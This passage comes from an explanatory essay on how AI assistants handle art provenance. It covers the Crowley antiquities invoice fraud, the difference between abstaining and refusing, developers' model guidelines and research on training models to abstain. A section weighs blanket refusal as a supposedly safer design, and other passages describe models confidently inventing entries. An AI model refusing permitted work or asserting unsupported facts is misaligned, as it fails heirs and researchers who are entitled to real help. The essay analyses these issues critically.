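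- **Impossible dates.** A dealer who buys a picture before the firm opened, or a collector who owns one after their death, is the strongest sign on this list. Even so, reference works can disagree about dates. Some of Knoedler's own labels give 1846 as its founding year, while historians have argued for 1848 or 1857.

An entry with none of these signs can still be false. The citation for the phantom article gave a real journal, a real issue, the right date and a noted scholar as the author. Marcyk says invented references have become harder to spot as chatbots have improved. The signs can help a reader decide which entries to check first, but the others should be checked too.

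### The Crowley invoices

A false history supported by paper documents gives a checker much more to examine, as a recent fraud case shows. In October 2022 Andrew Crowley asked Sotheby's in London to sell three stone figures, supposedly from the Cyclades islands in Greece and at least 3,000 years old. He said he had inherited them from his grandfather, and he supplied invoices from a London dealer dated 1976. None of the accounts of the case mentions AI.

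Specialists at Sotheby's noticed inconsistencies, and the firm's legal department contacted the police. According to LBC's *Fraudster's plot foiled after trying to sell fake 'ancient' statues to Sotheby's*, the invoices contained several spelling mistakes, including one in the supplier's title.

The physical evidence was stronger. Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit* describes three findings:

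- The text looked typewritten, but it came from a modern printer of a kind that was not in widespread use in the 1970s.
- Detectives traced the designer of the typeface to the United States and, with the FBI's help, obtained a statement that nobody had used it before 2001.
- The dealer's embossed logo was the work of a pen or an artist's tool, not a stamp.

Crowley pleaded guilty to fraud in February 2026. On 22 May a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence, so he did not go to prison, although Pryor (2026) is headlined *Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud*.

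Suppose Crowley had sent Sotheby's only a sentence of the kind a chatbot might write: "Bought from K. J. Hewett, London, 1976." The police would have had nothing physical to examine, and a search for the name would have found a real antiquities dealer who had worked with Sotheby's in the 1950s and 1960s. Pryor reports that The Art Newspaper also checked the address the invoice gave for a John Crowley and found nobody of that name registered there in 1976. That check didn't depend on the physical invoice, but it did require an address, which the sentence doesn't give. Sotheby's would have had to ask for the invoice or look for Hewett's own records.

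Physical tests can show that an invoice is forged, but not that the purchase it describes never happened, since an owner who has lost a genuine receipt might fake a replacement. The judge accepted that Crowley had inherited the figures from his grandfather and believed they were ancient, although the police think they are modern replicas. The forensic work discredited the invoices but didn't establish where the grandfather got the figures.

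## When should an assistant decline to fill a gap?

Suppose Andrew Crowley had asked a chatbot where his grandfather bought the stone figures before he went to Sotheby's. The right response would have been an abstention, which means saying that a fact is unknown while still helping with the rest of the task. If he had asked for a dealer's invoice dated 1976, the right response would have been a refusal, which means declining to carry out all or part of a request.

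An assistant should abstain when it has no record for an entry, whoever is asking, and refuse when the work would help to deceive somebody, even if it has every record it needs. Confusing the two does harm, because an heir who is told "I can't help with Nazi-era provenance" may think the subject is off limits, when the assistant could help to find records. If the assistant tells a forger "I have no information about that invoice", the forger may think it would produce one if given more information.

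### Five requests

| Request | What to supply | What to leave blank | What would justify refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find this object's history" | Records from a search, with links to the pages; possible matches and how they differ from the object | Any owner, sale or mark without a record | Almost nothing, unless the user reveals a plan to deceive |
| "Tidy my notes" | Consistent order, spelling and date format; translations | Missing dates and missing links between owners | An instruction to cut a known seizure or theft so that a buyer won't see it |
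| "Fill the years 1933 to 1945" | Documented entries for those years; catalogues and archives to search | Every period without a record | A wish to replace a known history with a cleaner one |
| "Make this weak history more convincing" | Sources for existing entries; a list of evidence that is still missing | Any new entry without a record | A request for invented owners, a backdated letter or wording that hides a gap |
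| "Write a clearly fictional example" | Invented names, sales and marks, each labelled as fiction | Real dealers' stock numbers and real archive references | A request to remove the labels or to fit the example to an object for sale |

Even tidying notes, seemingly the safest of these tasks, can introduce an error without adding a name. Anna's notes on her inherited drawing included the line "Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin, by 1931 (AI, check!)". If an assistant deleted the bracketed warning as clutter, the guess would look like an established entry. The assistant should instead move the line to a list of leads and tell her about any change beyond spelling and layout.

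When a user asks an assistant to fill the years 1933 to 1945 in a drawing's ownership history, the assistant can treat this as a request to search for records from those years, which may not exist. If it finds a 1938 exhibition label with an owner's name, the label is evidence of who owned the drawing in that year only. The assistant should leave the years before and after 1938 open, because the drawing could have changed hands before or after the exhibition.

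Anna may want a "more convincing" history because an auction house has told her that hers is weak, and she may be asking how to strengthen it. An assistant can suggest that she scan the receipt, photograph the back of the drawing and write down what her family remembers, with names and dates. It can also make her wording clearer. It shouldn't change "bought in Munich, 1968" to "from a distinguished Munich collection", which adds no name but implies a collection nobody has documented.

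Invented entries have legitimate uses, such as teaching museum staff to spot them. Each one should be labelled as fictional within the entry itself, because people copy single lines without the heading. A fictional invoice is riskier than a fictional entry. If it had a real dealer's letterhead and a believable stock number, someone could turn it into a forgery by cropping out the word "example", so an assistant should invent the dealer too.

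### A reply to an honest owner

Suppose Anna had uploaded a photograph of her drawing and the receipt, then written, "Please give me the complete ownership history from 1926 to today." A good reply might read:

> I don't know who owned the drawing from 1926 to 1968, so I have left those years open. The receipt shows that your grandfather bought it in Munich in 1968. By your own account, it then passed to you by descent, which a will or family letter would support. The gap includes the Nazi period, so I'd ask you to keep it visible if you send this history to a valuer or an auction house. The back of the sheet may have stamps, labels or numbers, and you can compare any stamp with Lugt's online database of collectors' marks. The seller named on the receipt may have left business records that show where the drawing came from. German Sales and the Getty Provenance Index cover many German auctions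 before 1945, so you could search them for the artist's name and compare the subject and size. Finding nothing wouldn't prove that nobody sold the drawing in those years. If you send me the measurements and a photograph of the back, I can help you read the marks and plan the searches.

The reply doesn't include a dealer's name, even as a suggestion. A name such as Lenz would be a poor lead, because Anna might search for it, find a similar one and stop looking. A place to search is more useful and easier to check, since she can open the Getty index and see within a minute whether it covers Berlin auctions. The reply also identifies Anna as the source for the last entry, because a valuer may be happy to accept her word but should know that the entry relies on it.

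### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. Neither seems to discuss object histories, so applying them here requires inference.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, "possibly with Galerie Torvald Lenz" is worse than a blank if the gallery never existed.

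One of the document's examples, about hashes, resembles the problem of lot numbers. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text and that nobody could guess. OpenAI accepts that a model may recall the hash of "hello", because many web pages print it. For "gremlin", the model's answer should express uncertainty and recommend a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash breaks the rules even if the answer includes "I believe". To a lesser extent, a model may also recall the lots in Fischer's famous 1939 sale, but it should treat a minor lot in a 1931 catalogue like the hash of "gremlin".

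OpenAI also wants models to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential, and to give approximate figures when they are unsure of a quantity. An entry can omit an uncertain price, and "about 1930" is a reasonable date. But "about lot 200" is useless because it doesn't identify the object.

OpenAI's August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. A question that begins "My grandfather bought this from Paul Rosenberg in 1938" has an unsupported premise if the family has no papers, so this guidance may matter as much for object histories as the rules on uncertainty do.

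Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should express exactly as much confidence as it has and should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. This would rule out some histories in which every word is correct. "Private collection, Munich; thence by descent" may be true of Anna's drawing, but a buyer could read it without learning that 42 years are missing.

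A model that hallucinates a false lot number without any sign that it is false breaks the rules on accuracy and confidence, but it isn't lying under either document. OpenAI defines lying as intentional, and Anthropic asks Claude to assert only what it believes. Fiction on request doesn't break either company's honesty rules. OpenAI gives the example of made-up government statistics for a satirical article, where the user has no reason to expect the truth. Anthropic calls such statements performative, meaning both sides know they aren't sincere claims.

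A deceptive document usually deceives someone outside the conversation. Anthropic treats helping to deceive others as a question of harm, not of Claude's own honesty. It doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive documents or help people who are trying to make them. In less clear cases, it asks Claude to weigh how likely and severe the harm is, and how much difference Claude's help would make.

Under OpenAI's simpler rule, the model should refuse to help users who reveal an illicit purpose, even with something it would do for anyone else. When the purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions, and it should never ask about them to decide whether to refuse. If a user writes that the Gestapo seized a picture and that buyers mustn't find out, the model should refuse even to tidy the listing. If Anna asks for a more convincing history, it should give her the honest version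 without questioning her motives.

These documents describe what the companies want, which isn't always what their models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's answers may not always match the constitution. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 often gave wrong answers on the AA-Omniscience test when it could have abstained.

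### An early reply from ChatGPT

In *Don't believe your eyes* (2023), an editorial about a display of fakes at the Courtauld Gallery in London, The Burlington Magazine describes asking ChatGPT for a provenance for the "Madonna of the Veil", a false Botticelli that the Sienese forger Umberto Giunti painted in the 1920s. ChatGPT recommended visiting the gallery's website or contacting the gallery.

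The editorial suggests, perhaps as a joke, that the software realized it was being asked to help a faker. Ignorance would explain the reply just as well, and a single answer can't show how reliable ChatGPT was. The editorial opens with ChatGPT's review of the display, written in the voice of an art enthusiast who had enjoyed the visit.

Referring the user to the gallery was better than inventing an owner, but it wasn't a full answer, because a forgery has an object history too. According to The Burlington Magazine, Giunti painted the picture in the 1920s, and the Courtauld received it in 1947 as part of Viscount Lee of Fareham's bequest. An assistant with that information could have given both entries and left the years between them open.

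### Can training teach a model to abstain?

The experiments on this question use general knowledge, mathematics, science and medicine, so their results are only indirect evidence about object histories.

Asking a model to be careful, for example by adding "this is for a restitution claim, so don't guess", may not be enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave leading models school mathematics, medical exam and hard science questions, and warned them that wrong answers would bring severe penalties. The models almost never abstained, though some of that confidence was justified, since they were accurate on many such questions. Newer models can behave differently. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for a missing reference.

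Mohamadi and colleagues propose changing the training instead, by penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions. This sets a confidence threshold like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Mohamadi and colleagues also suggest using an abstention as a signal to ask again, with either the same model or another one. A second attempt may succeed in mathematics, but if a lot number was not in the model's training data, asking again only gives it another chance to guess.

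Rewards can also make a model abstain too rarely or too often. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on factual questions. When only right answers earned a reward, accuracy rose steadily but abstention fell to zero early in training, leaving a high rate of hallucination. With a fixed reward for abstaining, the model abstained so much that its accuracy stopped improving and sometimes fell.

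Training can teach a model to abstain on a question it might later have answered. Some training methods have the model answer each question several times and then reinforce the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model tries a hard question eight times and produces six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average is −0.75. The abstentions are 0.75 above that average and the wrong answers 0.25 below it, so the model learns to abstain. Abstaining is right when the sale is missing from the model's training text, but when the sale is well documented, the user misses out on a true entry.

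*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives figures for what users lose when a model can abstain. A model trained with a reward based on retrieved documents abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about named people, places and works, and on 27.5% of the hard science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so a model that used to give 40 right answers in 100 would still give more than 34. The model still answered the other 44.8% of PopQA and 72.5% of GPQA, and many of those answers could be wrong.

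Other work suggests the loss can be small. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the reward during training according to how the model's repeated answers to a question turned out. Their model kept its original accuracy and abstained better than one with a fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions. Since that is only just over half, it isn't yet clear that varying the reward helps with any particular kind of question.

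Even a large fall in false answers could leave most of the remaining entries wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model answers 100 questions about minor auction lots and gets ten right. Training then removes half of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, which leaves 45 wrong and 8.5 right. The share of wrong answers among those it still gives is

45/53.5 ≈ 84%

The training has prevented 45 false entries but also 1.5 true ones, which seems worthwhile. Anna would still need to check any answers she got from the model.

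### Would it be safer to refuse more often?

A cautious developer might have a general chatbot decline every question about ownership in the Nazi years or the origins of antiquities, and send the user to a specialist. The main argument for this is that an invented entry usually harms people who aren't in the conversation. A family looking for a stolen painting may never hear about an invented sale, let alone have the chance to object to it.

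Warnings may not do enough to protect users. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi argue that assistants that search the records of institutions such as the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg blur the search for documents with the interpretation of them. The Parliament's page, for example, invited users to type a search, but its suggested questions included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" Finn and Khosrowi write that it is unclear how well disclaimers work, since users may not know enough to recognise an error. By that reasoning, adding a warning to the end of a fluent ownership history does not make it a careful answer.

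The objection to broad refusal is that it would hurt the people with the fewest alternatives. A large auction house has specialists and a legal department, but an heir may not read German, a small museum may have no provenance researcher, and an honest owner may face an insurance dispute over a mistake that a good search could have caught. Refusal also wouldn't stop a fraudster, who can type "private collection, Berlin" without help. Anthropic says more generally that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Its examples of excessive caution include refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm, assuming bad intent, and giving a weaker answer without telling the user.

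Specialists also have limited time. If a chatbot sent every owner to an archive without first helping them read a label or find the right catalogue, archivists would have to do that work too. Finn and Khosrowi themselves see great value in these assistants as finding aids, particularly for connecting documents that share no keywords. They want the institutions to keep the tools but describe them more carefully.

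An assistant that declines to fill only the entries it can't document doesn't have to judge who is asking, which answers most of this objection. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people send the same message and choosing the best response for all of them. For "Fill the years 1933 to 1945", those people would probably include heirs, students, dealers and a few cheats. The assistant could give everyone the documented entries, mark the gap and suggest places to search. This would help the honest people without giving the cheats a false owner to put in a listing. Refusing the whole request would also stop the cheats, but it wouldn't help anyone else.

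A model can leave an unsupported entry blank only if it has some sign that the support is missing. A record attached to the wrong object can look supported because it cites a real catalogue. For example, the sale of a different Dix watercolour would go unnoticed unless somebody compared the two sheets. A dishonest user or a careless cataloguer could also delete a marked gap after copying the answer.

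Too strict a standard would be unfair to heirs whose families lost their papers along with their art. If Anna's mother remembered seeing the drawing in a relative's Berlin flat in 1938, an assistant should record that as testimony even if there is no invoice, and include her name and the date she gave it: "According to the owner's mother, in a relative's flat in Berlin, 1938 [interview, 2026]." A later researcher could then look for the relative in other records.

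Firm refusal makes the most sense when someone asks an assistant to fabricate evidence, such as a letter, an invoice or a gallery label, that they intend to pass off as old. Refusing does little harm to honest owners, because they have no use for a new invoice with an old date.
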